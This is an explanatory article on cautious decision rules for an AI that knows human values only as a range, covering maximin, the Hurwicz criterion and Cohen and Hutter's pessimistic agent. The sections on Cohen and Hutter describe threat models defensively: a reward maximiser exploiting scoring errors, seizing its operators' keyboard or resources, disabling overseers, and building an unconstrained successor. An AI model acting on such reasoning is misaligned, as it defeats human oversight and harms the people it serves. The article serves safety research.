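# Cautious decision rules for an AI that knows human values only within a range

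## What it means to know human values only as a range

A conservative decision rule is a procedure for choosing among actions whose exact value is unknown, and it gives special weight to the ways a choice could go badly. The best-known rules of this kind come from statistics and economics, where the unknown is usually a fact about the world, such as next year's harvest or the effect of a drug. Researchers in artificial intelligence have also applied these rules to cases where the unknown is what people want. A program that answers questions or manages files acts for somebody, so its designers have to give it some account of that person's wishes. That account is often too rough for the designers to tell whether a given action would do a lot of good or cause harm.

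### Reward functions, policies and value hypotheses

Human values are usually represented as numbers. A reward function gives a number to each action an agent (anything that chooses actions, whether a person or a program) might take in each situation. A policy specifies an action for every situation the agent may meet. The worth of a policy is the total reward expected from following it, and in most models later rewards count for somewhat less than early ones.

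A value hypothesis is one candidate account of what people want, in the form of a function that gives every outcome a number. The number stands for how much the outcome is worth to the people concerned if the hypothesis is correct. An action is worth as much as the outcome it leads to or, where chance plays a part, the probability-weighted average worth of its possible outcomes. Since an outcome can be a whole course of events, value hypotheses are more general than reward functions. Adding up the rewards along a course of events gives a number for the whole, so every reward function supplies a value hypothesis, but not every value hypothesis can be written as a reward function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a sum of step-by-step rewards cannot easily express the wish to keep a promise, unless the description of each step already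 records what somebody promised earlier. The paper also criticizes AI researchers for using the word "reward" for different things: the desirability of a state in itself, its usefulness as a means, a goal, and a biological signal that promotes learning.

When several value hypotheses are compatible with everything the designers know, the value interval of an action a runs from its lowest worth under any of these hypotheses to its highest. This interval is [min v(a), max v(a)], where v(a) is the worth of a under hypothesis v.

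### The office assistant

The example used throughout is an office assistant, a program with access to its employer's files, which can do nothing, tidy a little, or reorganise the whole archive. Three hypotheses about the employer remain open. Perhaps she wants as much order as she can get (v1). Perhaps she wants order but would miss some of the old folders (v2). Or perhaps the apparent mess is a filing system she knows her way around, and a reorganisation would destroy it (v3).

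| Action | v1 | v2 | v3 | Value interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | [0, 0] |
| Tidy a little | 4 | 3 | −1 | [−1, 4] |
| Reorganise the archive | 10 | 6 | −8 | [−8, 10] |

Under v1 and v2, reorganising is best, tidying is second and doing nothing is worst. Under v3, the order is reversed. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), decision theorists agree that a choice should respect dominance, which means that nobody should pick an action if another does at least as well in every case and better in some. The hard part is choosing among the actions this rule allows, and here it allows all three.

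The last column of the table gives only the lowest and highest value of each action, so it leaves out v2, which never produces either. It also doesn't show which hypothesis produces which end of an interval, and this affects what is at stake in choosing between two actions. In the table, tidying and reorganising both do best under v1 and worst under v3, and reorganising instead of tidying gains 6 if v1 is true and loses 7 if v3 is true. If tidying were worth −1 under v1 and 4 under v3, its interval would still be [−1, 4], but reorganising instead would gain 11 if v1 is true and lose 12 if v3 is true.

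The intervals can even hide the fact that one action is better than another under every hypothesis. Suppose the assistant has a fourth option, to tidy a little and label the boxes, worth 5, 4 and 0 under the three hypotheses. Its interval, [0, 5], overlaps with the [−1, 4] of plain tidying, so judging by the intervals alone, either could be better. But the table shows that tidying with labels is worth 1 more whichever hypothesis is true. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) gives a similar example, in which a test that compares only intervals leaves five options, more than a test that compares the options case by case.

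A rule that uses only each action's worst and best case doesn't need the table. *Decision Making under Interval Uncertainty* assumes only a lowest and a highest value for each option, such as [0, 5], [4, 5] and [1, 3] in one example. A rule needs the table if it compares two actions under the same hypothesis or attaches a probability to each hypothesis. Even a rule that uses only the worst case needs it if the assistant may toss a coin to decide between two actions. A fair toss between tidying and reorganising has an average value of −4.5 under the least favourable hypothesis in the original table and −2 after the entries are exchanged, although each action's interval stays the same.

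### How a range differs from a probability

A value interval gives the range in which an action's worth may lie, but not which values in that range are more likely. A probability distribution adds that information. If each of the three hypotheses has a probability of one third, reorganising the archive is worth about 2.7 on average. If v3 has a probability of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, the average is −1.6. The interval is [−8, 10] in both cases. Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, call uncertainty "strict" when one has only the set of candidates, without probabilities.

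It is tempting to answer that a person who knows nothing about the likelihoods should simply treat them as equal, in which case a range would be only a lazily stated distribution. The standard reason for doubting this is a puzzle about an urn, due to Daniel Ellsberg, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) sets out. The urn holds ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". For somebody who maximises expected winnings, the first choice makes sense only if red is likelier than blue and the second only if blue is likelier than red, so no single set of probabilities fits both. A range does leave room for them: the chance of red is exactly one third, while the chance of blue lies anywhere between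 0 and two thirds. Whether the choices are reasonable remains in dispute, and some experiments have found the pattern rarer than its fame suggests. But the puzzle does at least show that "between 0 and two thirds" and "one third" are different states of opinion, on which people act differently. (The urn also repeats the lesson of the exchanged entries. Blue and yellow each have a chance between 0 and two thirds, and the two chances must add up to two thirds, a fact that the pair of ranges omits.)

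Philosophers of probability distinguish a range that contains a correct number nobody has found yet from a range used because no correct number exists. The employer may have a settled opinion about her archive that the assistant has not learned, or she may never have formed one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take the second possibility seriously for human values in general. Their example is a person who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither, without regarding them as equally good. For such cases, they recommend intervals in place of single utilities, among other devices. The distinction matters in practice because further questions can narrow the range if a correct number exists, but may not if there is none. Most of the technical work assumes that a true value exists.

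### Where ranges come from

The simplest source of a range is a user or an expert who states lower and upper bounds, which is far easier than giving exact figures. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, give three reasons why exact figures are hard to get. People find it difficult to express the strength of a preference as a number. They would have to do so for every combination of situation and action, and one of the paper's test problems, dividing computing resources between just two servers, already had 900 combinations. They also tend to confuse the value of a state in itself with the value of what it makes possible.

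Questions can then bring the two bounds closer together. Regan and Boutilier have the system ask whether a reward is at least b, the midpoint of the current interval. A yes raises the lower bound to b and a no lowers the upper bound to b, so either answer halves the interval. If reorganising the archive could be worth anything from −8 to 10, the first question would be whether it is worth at least 1, and a no would leave the interval [−8, 1]. If only the three hypotheses in the table were possible, the same no would rule out v1 and v2, leaving one. Few people can answer a question about a bare number, so the system can instead ask them to choose between two outcomes, one of which is a gamble. Observed behaviour can also provide bounds. If the employer always finds a paper in the pile within seconds, hypotheses on which the pile is worthless to her become implausible, provided that she acts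 more or less according to her preferences.

Developers of language models instead get their numbers from a reward model, a program that scores answers. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train the reward model to predict which of the two a person would choose. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. An ordinary reward model outputs a single score with no indication of how uncertain it is, as *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) observes. Training several reward models produces a spread of scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five on the same data with the same settings. They varied only the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of the part of the model that outputs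 the score. The lowest and highest of the five scores for an answer form a value interval.

The five scores don't have to be treated as a range, though. Hahami and colleagues treat them as a distribution by giving each model the same probability, and they note that a worst-case rule discards everything in that distribution except the minimum. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also cites earlier work that found only a weak relation between disagreement among reward models and their actual errors.

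A range can also come from cutting off the less likely part of a probability distribution. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that assigns probabilities to world-models, each of which predicts the results of the agent's actions, including rewards. The agent keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their total probability exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 95%. It then follows the policy with the best worst case across those models. Value hypotheses are not world-models, but the same cut works on them. If v1, v2 and v3 have probabilities 0.6, 0.37 and 0.03, a 95% threshold keeps the first two, and the interval for reorganising the archive shrinks from [−8, 10] to [6, 10]. A 98% threshold keeps all three, so the interval remains [−8, 10]. A hypothesis with a probability of 3% thus counts either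 fully or not at all, depending on a threshold that the designers picked.

### Zero and unit

The zero point and the unit of all these numbers are conventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with holidays. Suppose somebody prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and would be just as happy with Bangkok for certain as with a lottery that gives a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. Bangkok then lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. We can represent this with the numbers 0, 3/4 and 1, or equally well with 1, 4 and 5, because only the ratios between the gaps matter. Arbital's *Utility function* notes that an agent will behave exactly as before if you add 5 to all its utilities or multiply them all by 12.

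That is true of a single value hypothesis. To compare several, someone has to align their zeros and units. The office table sets the zero of every column at the outcome of doing nothing, so its first row contains only zeros. An outcome used this way is called the status quo baseline. Adding 10 to each entry under v3 changes the column to 10, 9 and 2. The column still represents the same preferences, but the intervals of all three actions change, so a worst-case rule may choose a different action.

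Engineers meet this problem in practice. When a reward model learns from comparisons, the training fixes only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so each model's scores can be shifted by a different constant for every prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the minimum over several such models is then meaningless. They added a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. The unit of value is also arbitrary. Two people may have identical preferences, even over lotteries, while one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option, and their choices won't reveal the difference. The office example therefore depends on the assumption that −8 under v3 is larger in magnitude than 6 under v2.

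### Five positions

The assistant could use several rules to choose an action from such a table. Maximin picks the action whose worst case is best. The Hurwicz criterion scores each action by a weighted average of its worst and best cases, with a weight η between 0 and 1 on the worst, so η = 1 gives maximin. Minimax regret measures how much worse an action does under each hypothesis than the best available action under that hypothesis, and picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. Instead of using these three conservative rules, some people would put probabilities on the value hypotheses and take the action with the highest average worth. Others would accept that several actions may be permissible with no ranking among them. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) makes this last distinction in general terms, separating rules that return a single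 option from rules that may return several incomparable ones.

For an AI system in particular, the dispute among the five is about whether a rule keeps the system's impact on the world low, whether it leads the system to do nothing, and what happens when the range is wrong. The range can be wrong because the true value lies outside it or because hypotheses too implausible to take seriously have widened it.

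## The case for planning against the worst case

Maximin chooses the action a with the highest min v(a), where the minimum is over the value hypotheses v. In the office example, the minimums are 0 for doing nothing, −1 for tidying a little and −8 for reorganising the archive, so the assistant does nothing. Letting it choose randomly among the three actions can't raise the minimum above 0, because every mixture of them is worth 0 or less under v3.

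The main argument for the rule is that it gives a guarantee without using probabilities. If one of the hypotheses is correct, the chosen action is worth at least its worst-case value, and no other action has a higher worst-case value. The employer may miss a gain of 10, but she won't lose a filing system that only she understood, and nobody has to justify a guess about how likely v3 is.

### Wald's game against nature

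The mathematician Abraham Wald (1902–1950) brought the rule into statistics, where the unknown is usually the probability distribution that produced the data. His book *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) describes two ways of choosing a decision procedure. One is to minimise the average risk, where risk means expected loss. This requires a prior (probabilities for the candidate distributions before seeing the data). A statistician without a prior can instead minimise the maximum risk. Some writers call the rule minimax because minimising the largest loss amounts to maximising the lowest worth. In a journal article with the same title as the book, Wald used theorems about games to prove that a minimax procedure exists under rather weak conditions.

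These games are zero-sum and have two players, so one player wins whatever the other loses. John von Neumann had published a major paper on them in 1928, and a biography of Wald on the University of St Andrews website notes some disagreement about how much that paper influenced him. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* explains the step from games to decisions, in which nature becomes the opponent and the decision maker plans as if it were hostile.

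The comparison with games also links maximin to probabilities. Wald's first paper on decisions contained the least favourable prior, the prior that makes the best achievable average as low as possible. In the office example, any prior that gives v3 a probability of 0.8 or more is least favourable, because no action then has an average worth above 0. Doing nothing maximises average worth under such a prior, and maximin also recommends it.

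Maximin's guarantee holds whether or not anybody believes v3, even though a critic can describe the rule as unreasonable confidence in v3. The hostile opponent is only a device for finding the action with the best worst case. We also have a reason to expect bad cases from AI systems more often than chance would produce them. A program that searches many plans for the highest score tends to find plans that score well because the scoring is wrong. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites several arguments that a sufficiently capable reward maximiser would exploit such errors in harmful, unanticipated ways.

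### Deriving maximin from axioms

Expected utility theory recommends the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility, and it rests on axioms about rational preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; final journal version 1989) gave a form of maximin the same kind of foundation.

Gilboa and Schmeidler begin with another of Ellsberg's puzzles. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B holds 100 balls, each black or red, in an unknown proportion. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn wins $100. People tend to be indifferent between black and red within each urn, but prefer a bet on urn A to a bet on urn B. No single probability for black in urn B fits these preferences. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that a person considers a set of probabilities and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility over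 the set. If she thinks urn B may hold anywhere from 40 to 60 black balls, the lowest expected winnings from either bet on urn B are $40, while the expected winnings from a bet on urn A are $50.

Now suppose she tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B. Her chance of winning is one half whatever the proportion, so she wins $50 on average. The coin hedges the bet because any proportion that lowers her chance with one colour raises it equally with the other.

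Expected utility theory rules out this gain through its independence axiom. If you prefer f to g, the axiom requires that you also prefer a lottery between f and h to a lottery between g and h at the same odds, whatever h is. The same holds for indifference. Let f be the bet on black in urn B, and let g and h both be the bet on red. Since f and g are equally good, the axiom implies that the coin toss between black and red is as good as betting on red. But the person in the example values the toss at $50 and the bet on red at $40.

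Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the axiom so that it applies only when h is constant, meaning its outcome is the same however the unknown facts turn out, so h can't serve as a hedge. They use six axioms in all. In the table, a "state" is one way the unknown facts may turn out, and a "mixture" is a lottery between options.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Weak order | The person can compare any two options. If f is at least as good as g, and g is at least as good as h, then f is at least as good as h. |
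| Certainty-independence | Mixing two options with the same constant option, at the same odds, doesn't change which of them she prefers. |
| Continuity | If f is better than g and g is better than h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g, and some other mixture of f and h is worse than g. |
| Monotonicity | If f is at least as good as g in every state, f is at least as good overall. |
| Uncertainty aversion | If f and g are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as f. |
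| Non-degeneracy | She isn't indifferent between all options. |

The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy the first five axioms if and only if some utility function u and some set C of probability distributions represent them in the following way. She weakly prefers f to g exactly when

min over P in C of E_P[u(f)] ≥ min over P in C of E_P[u(g)],

where E_P is the average under distribution P. The set C is convex, so it includes every weighted average of the distributions in it. Her preferences determine u except for its zero and unit. With non-degeneracy they also determine C.

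An expected utility maximiser also satisfies all six axioms, including uncertainty aversion. For her, C contains one distribution, and a mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as either. The two theories differ over whether independence should hold for every h or only for constant ones, and so over whether a hedge can have value in itself. Gilboa and Schmeidler defend the restriction to constants by pointing out that people can picture a mixture with a constant more easily than a mixture with an arbitrary option, and so are less likely to reverse their preferences.

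At the other extreme, if C contains every possible distribution, the lowest average is the worst case, and the rule becomes maximin. When C is between these extremes, the rule can be less cautious than maximin. Suppose the assistant accepts that v3 has a probability of at most 0.4, but knows nothing about how the remaining probability divides between v1 and v2. The lowest average is then 0 for doing nothing, 0.4 for reorganising and 1.4 for tidying, so the assistant tidies.

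The theorem doesn't determine which set the assistant should use, because C comes from the preferences of whoever satisfies the axioms. Gilboa and Schmeidler offer a second interpretation, in which C is the set of distributions that are possible in a statistical problem. They quote Wald's view that a minimax solution is reasonable when a prior "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter", and conclude that their axioms imply his criterion. Their theorem has a single utility function and uncertainty about the state of nature, so to apply it to human values we have to treat "v3 is the correct account of what she wants" as a state and rely on the common zero and unit of the office table. Doing nothing is then a constant option, because it is worth 0 in every column.

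### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Plain maximin is too strict for a program that keeps learning, because almost any action is disastrous under some conceivable model of the world. Cohen and Hutter cite an experimental finding from 2003 that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their agent therefore plans only for its most probable world-models, up to the threshold described earlier, which they call β. With a higher β, the agent keeps more models and is more pessimistic.

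After each action the agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, updates the probabilities of its world-models, and again chooses which ones to keep. It then selects the policy π with the highest pessimistic value, which is the minimum of V(π, ν) over the kept world-models ν. Here V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward from following π if ν is true. The agent either acts on the selected policy or defers to a mentor, who chooses the action instead. The mentor may be a human or a program that the designers already trust.

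The agent decides whether to defer by sampling. It assigns probabilities to models of the mentor based on the mentor's past actions. It draws one mentor-model and one world-model at random according to their probabilities, and calculates the value X of acting as that mentor would in that world. It defers if X is greater than Y + Z, where Y is its own pessimistic value and Z is a positive random number. For instance, if Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and X is 0.9 and Y is 0.5, the agent defers with a probability of 20%. If Y is also 0.9, it doesn't defer. It always defers when Y is 0, that is, when the worst case for every policy is no reward at all.

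The agent needs a mentor because pessimism discourages it from trying new things, and so from learning. When the mentor acts, the agent sees the results. If the mentor's approach kept looking better, the agent would still defer now and then, and the kept models would come to predict the results of that approach correctly. The agent's pessimistic estimate of the approach's value would then rise to the true value, and the agent could adopt the approach. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy at least approaches that of the mentor's policy in the long run. The probability of deferring goes to zero. They give no bound on how long either takes.

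Learning the best possible policy is a more ambitious aim than matching a mentor, but it can destroy the agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, found that, under an assumption about the environment, an agent guaranteed to approach the best policy in every computable environment is certain to be destroyed or incapacitated eventually. To be sure that it has missed nothing, such an agent must eventually try everything, including actions from which it can't recover.

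The pessimistic agent also does more than copy its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, "heads" with a reward of 1 and "tails" with a reward of 1/2. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however high β is.

### Events without precedent

Cohen's thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, summarises the agent's main safety property: if a mentor would never cause some novel event, a sufficiently pessimistic agent trained with that mentor's help would probably avoid causing it. The designers don't need to know what the event is, only an upper limit on the computing needed to recognise it from the history of actions, observations and rewards.

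Cohen and Hutter's proof compares the true world-model, μ, with a second model, μ_E. The two make the same predictions until E, an event that has never happened, occurs. After that, μ_E predicts zero reward for ever. Because the models agree until E, observations made before it can't change the ratio between their probabilities. If β is high enough, the agent keeps μ_E among its models, so any policy that would cause E at once has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent follows a policy with a positive pessimistic value if there is one, and otherwise defers to the mentor.

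The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, throughout its existence, is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)).

Here w(μ) is the agent's starting probability for the true model μ, and c_E is the starting probability of the doomsday model μ_E divided by that of μ. The product in the denominator is therefore the starting probability of μ_E. The chance of failure stays below δ if 1 − β is smaller than δ times that probability.

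The required β can be very close to 1. If w(μ) is 1/100 and c_E is 1/1000, keeping the chance of failure to at most 1% takes a β of 0.9999999. At a β of 0.95 the bound is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter reply that w(μ) is less of an obstacle than it appears, because letting the mentor take all the actions for a while before the agent starts would in practice raise the probability of the true model. With w(μ) close to 1, a β of about 0.99999 would be enough. But this training would not change c_E, because no observation can separate μ from μ_E. The value of c_E also tends to be smaller for events that are more complicated to describe.

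In a plain-language account of Cohen and Hutter's work, Cohen wrote that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started to act. He was unsure how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could confidently call safe. The researcher Rohin Shah commented that the agent might always defer. The theorem about deferral rules this out for every β below 1, but it sets no time limit, so the agent might still defer for longer than anyone would wait.

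Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a very cautious agent could still outperform a human mentor. An agent with a β of 0.99 should act on any pattern that its observations make more than 99% certain, and they suspect that people very often overlook such patterns. The coin example is their only formal case of an agent doing better than its mentor.

The theorem covers an event E only when an action causes it immediately. "The agent does something that will probably lead to E later" is also an event, and the theorem can apply to it separately, but recognising it may take more computation than recognising E. The theorem also doesn't cover the mentor's mistakes. When the agent defers, the mentor may cause E, and from then on E has a precedent.

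It follows that the agent will probably never take an action the mentor would never take, provided that recognising such actions is within the same computing limit. An unprecedented event that can be recognised within that limit will also probably never help the agent get reward, because its pessimistic value after the event would be zero. This bears on the worry that an AI system would seize resources or disable its overseers because doing so helps with almost any goal.

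### Rewards and human values

These results depend on strong assumptions. The true world-model must be in the agent's set of models, and the mentor's actual policy must be in its set of mentor-models. The agent observes its rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and the rewards it actually receives must always exceed some fixed positive number. Otherwise its pessimistic value could repeatedly drop to 0, and it might keep deferring to the mentor indefinitely. According to Cohen, breaking this last condition would affect the performance results but not the safety results. The agent is also assumed to have unlimited computing power, so in practice people could run it only with a very simple set of models.

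The agent is uncertain about the world, including how the world produces rewards, and not directly about what people want. In the office example, nobody shows the assistant how much each action was worth, so it can't rule out v3 by watching its reward. Jessica Taylor's proposal for a low-impact agent does apply a worst-case rule to hypotheses about values.

Still, two world-models may differ about rewards in a way that resembles a disagreement about values. Cohen and Hutter imagine a computer in Oxford that receives its rewards from an operator at a keyboard. The reward depends on how satisfied the operators are in one model, and on which keys somebody presses in the other. Both models fit everything the agent has seen. If the keyboard model is correct, the agent gets the most reward by taking control of the keyboard, and keeping control might require taking over a great deal else. An ordinary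 reward maximiser would have reason to try this and see what happens. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models evaluates the takeover by whichever model predicts less reward. The takeover would hardly satisfy the operators, so its pessimistic value is low.

The argument has the same structure as maximin over v1, v2 and v3, and Cohen expects it to work at a much lower β than the theorem needs for a catastrophe. He and Hutter present it as motivation rather than a result. The argument also has a gap that would apply to the assistant, since operators may be satisfied without having what they really want.

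### Successors and tests

Later work has simplified the agent and looked for versions that people could run. Ebtekar and Cohen replace the minimum over models with a change to the reward scale. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large, even though it has never received a negative reward. It then maximises ordinary expected reward. Once it is getting high rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a great deal to lose, hence the name "Golden Handcuffs".

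If an agent assigns probability p to receiving a reward of −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 999, a probability of 0.2% lowers this limit to −1, and a mentor takes over whenever the expected value is −1 or lower. Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them, with a probability that falls from 1/10 at step 1,000 to 1/100 at step 1,000,000. The result resembles worst-case planning, but the agent's caution comes from averaging over a probability distribution.

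Ebtekar and Cohen improve on the older agent in two ways. The number of steps, out of the first T, at which their agent falls noticeably short of the best mentor grows roughly as T to the power 2/3 at most, so the share of such steps shrinks to zero at a known rate. And if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event and C is a constant, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. This guarantee holds with certainty and doesn't depend on how complex the environment is. However, each additional bit in K doubles the required L, and their upper limit on the expected number of safety takeovers grows in proportion to L.

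The agent is still not computable. It also treats good and bad surprises alike, so it can't surpass its mentors if doing so would count as a simple unprecedented event. And it might build a successor without the same constraints, which a mentor who overrides the original may be unable to stop.

Some researchers study the same caution in simpler settings. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) keeps a mentor available to an agent whose mistakes may be permanent. Because a capable mentor can be expensive or unavailable, Plaut (2025) studies what an agent can achieve alone in *Learning When Not to Learn*. In his model, the agent can abstain for a reward of 0 or commit for a reward that is at most 1 but may be negative without limit. A learner that always commits on the first round can fall infinitely far short of the best strategy on average. If every case is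 very unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to find out where committing would earn a positive reward. Abstaining plays the same role as doing nothing in the office, and Plaut's agent can safely do more only where cases resemble those it knows.

Practical versions give up some of the theory. The software repository *Pessimistic Agents*, by j-bernardi, replaces the full set of world-models with a range of estimates of each action's long-run value, and its agent relies on a low estimate. *Learning to be cautious* aims for an agent that works out for itself when a novel situation calls for caution, because designers who write the caution in by hand make errors. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) is closer to Cohen and Hutter's way of planning. Its agent maintains a set of models that are statistically consistent with the data and starts from conservative policies, some trained for the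 worst case. The paper reports that combining such policies with further safe learning was effective in experiments. Ebtekar and Cohen wrote in April 2026 that their own agent still needed experiments to test whether its balance of safety and performance could suit real tasks.

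## The case for weighing the worst case against the best: the Hurwicz criterion

Under maximin the office assistant does nothing, and the possible gain of 4 from tidying a little has no influence on the choice. The Hurwicz criterion counts the gain as well. It gives each action a the score

H(a) = η × min v(a) + (1 − η) × max v(a),

and picks the action with the highest score. The weight η is the same for every action. At η = 1 the rule is maximin, and at η = 0 only the best case counts.

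| Action | Score | η = 0.25 | η = 0.6 | η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tidy a little | 4 − 5η | 2.75 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Reorganise the archive | 10 − 18η | 5.5 | −0.8 | −6.2 |

The assistant reorganises the archive if η is below 6/13, or about 0.46, because 10 − 18η is then greater than 4 − 5η. It tidies if η is between 0.46 and 0.8, and does nothing if η is above 0.8. Even with three times as much weight on the worst case as on the best (η = 0.75), it tidies.

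The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed the rule in a discussion paper in February 1951. Richard Pettigrew recounts the rule's history in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). Hurwicz was interested in cases where the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities for the possible states of the world. Judging by his other notes from that year, he cared less about this particular formula than about the class of rules that use only the best and worst cases. Another such rule might vary the weight with the distance between the two. A defender of the Hurwicz criterion therefore has to explain both why the cases in between shouldn't count and why the two extremes should be combined in a fixed weighted average.

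### Deriving the weighted average

*Decision Making under Interval Uncertainty* derives the average by asking which certain value is exactly as good as an interval. Write u[a, b] for the certain value that a person would accept in exchange for an action worth somewhere between a and b. The derivation uses three conditions:

- **Bounds.** u[a, b] is at least a and at most b, so u[a, a] = a.
- **Scale.** Multiplying both ends by a positive number k multiplies u by k, since the choice of unit shouldn't matter.
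- **Additivity.** The value of two separate actions taken together, with the interval [a + c, b + d], is u[a, b] + u[c, d].

Let 1 − η stand for u[0, 1]. By the bounds condition, η lies between 0 and 1. By the scale condition, an interval from 0 to w has the value (1 − η)w. Any interval [a, b] is the sum of the certain value a and the interval [0, b − a], so additivity gives

u[a, b] = a + (1 − η)(b − a) = ηa + (1 − η)b.

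The last step only adds a value known exactly to an interval, so it needs a weaker condition than full additivity, namely that shifting both ends by the same amount shifts u by that amount. Urenda and Kreinovich, in *Economic Decision Making under Interval Uncertainty*, keep full additivity and replace the scale condition with monotonicity, which requires that raising either end never lowers u. Additivity makes u[0, 2] twice u[0, 1], u[0, 1/2] half of it, and so on for every fraction. Monotonicity then fixes the values in between.

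The shift condition is reasonable only if the shift is the same under every hypothesis. Adding 10 to the v3 column alone, as before, changes the intervals to [0, 10] for doing nothing, [3, 9] for tidying and [2, 10] for reorganising. The assistant then reorganises if η is below 0.5 and tidies if η is above 0.5. Doing nothing loses to reorganising at every η above 0. So a statement such as "η should be 0.9" means little until someone has chosen where zero lies under each hypothesis.

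Additivity raises a different problem. Suppose only v1 and v3 remain possible and the assistant can do two jobs. One is worth 4 under v1 and −1 under v3, and the other −1 under v1 and 4 under v3. With η = 0.8, each job scores 0, so by additivity the pair also scores 0, even though doing both jobs is worth 3 under either hypothesis.

Urenda and Kreinovich recognise that adding the ends of two intervals assumes the gains are unrelated, so they also consider a person who knows the gains may be related but not how. Suppose two options are each worth between 0 and 1, with η = 0.6. Depending on how the gains are related, the Hurwicz value of the pair lies anywhere between 0.4 and 1.4. Applying the criterion again to that range gives 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.8, which is the sum of the two separate values. They prove that the two results always match, and count this as a further argument for the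 criterion.

The same hypotheses determine the worth of both of the assistant's jobs, so it knows how the jobs relate, and the argument doesn't help it. The assistant would do better to apply the criterion to complete policies than to each job separately.

### Why only the extremes count

In *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (1972), Arrow and Hurwicz wanted to characterise complete ignorance, where nothing distinguishes one state of nature from another. Theories with subjective probabilities can express this only by making all the states equally likely. Arrow and Hurwicz wanted a criterion that didn't presuppose a fixed list of states.

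The office example shows why a fixed list is a problem. If v1, v2 and v3 are equally likely, reorganising has an average worth of about 2.7 and tidying has 2. Suppose the designers split v3 into two hypotheses with the same values as v3. In one, the employer remembers her piles by date, and in the other, by colour. If all four hypotheses are equally likely, reorganising averages 0 and tidying 1.25, so the choice changes although nobody has learned anything about her, while the Hurwicz scores stay the same.

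Pettigrew gives a simplified version of Arrow and Hurwicz's result. It has four conditions, stated here for value hypotheses:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Structure | Every option is at least as good as itself. If f is at least as good as g, and g is at least as good as h, then f is at least as good as h. |
| Weak dominance | If f is at least as good as g under every hypothesis, it is at least as good overall. If f is better under every hypothesis, it is better overall. |
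| Permutation invariance | Only the values matter, and not which hypothesis produces which value. |
| Coarse-graining invariance | If neither of two options distinguishes between two hypotheses, merging those hypotheses doesn't change the preference between the options. |

Together, these mild-looking conditions make the middle values irrelevant. We can write each option as its values under v1, v2 and v3, and compare (10, 10, −8) with (−8, −8, 10). Each option has the same value under v1 as under v2, so we can merge those two hypotheses, which leaves (10, −8) and (−8, 10). These are equally good by permutation invariance, so the original pair is too. Permutation invariance also makes (−8, −8, 10) as good as (10, −8, −8), so (10, 10, −8) and (10, −8, −8) are equally good. By weak dominance, reorganising the archive, at (10, 6, −8), is no better than the first of these and no worse than the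 second, so it is as good as both. The same argument holds if the 6 is replaced by any number from −8 to 10.

By the same reasoning, one option is better than another if both its worst and its best case are better. When one option has the better worst case and the other has the better best case, the four conditions don't settle the choice, which depends on η.

### An option that is never worse

The proof also shows the rule's most serious fault. Suppose the assistant can reorganise the archive by either destroying the old folders or keeping them. Both options are worth 10 under v1 and −8 under v3, but under v2 destroying the folders is worth −8 and keeping them is worth 10. Keeping them is never worse and is better by 18 under v2, yet the rule gives both options the same score, 10 − 18η, whatever η is.

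The stronger form of dominance introduced earlier requires the assistant to keep the folders. Arrow and Hurwicz use what Maskin's *Decision-Making Under Ignorance* describes as the weakest form. Pettigrew points out that the four conditions contradict one another if the stronger form replaces weak dominance.

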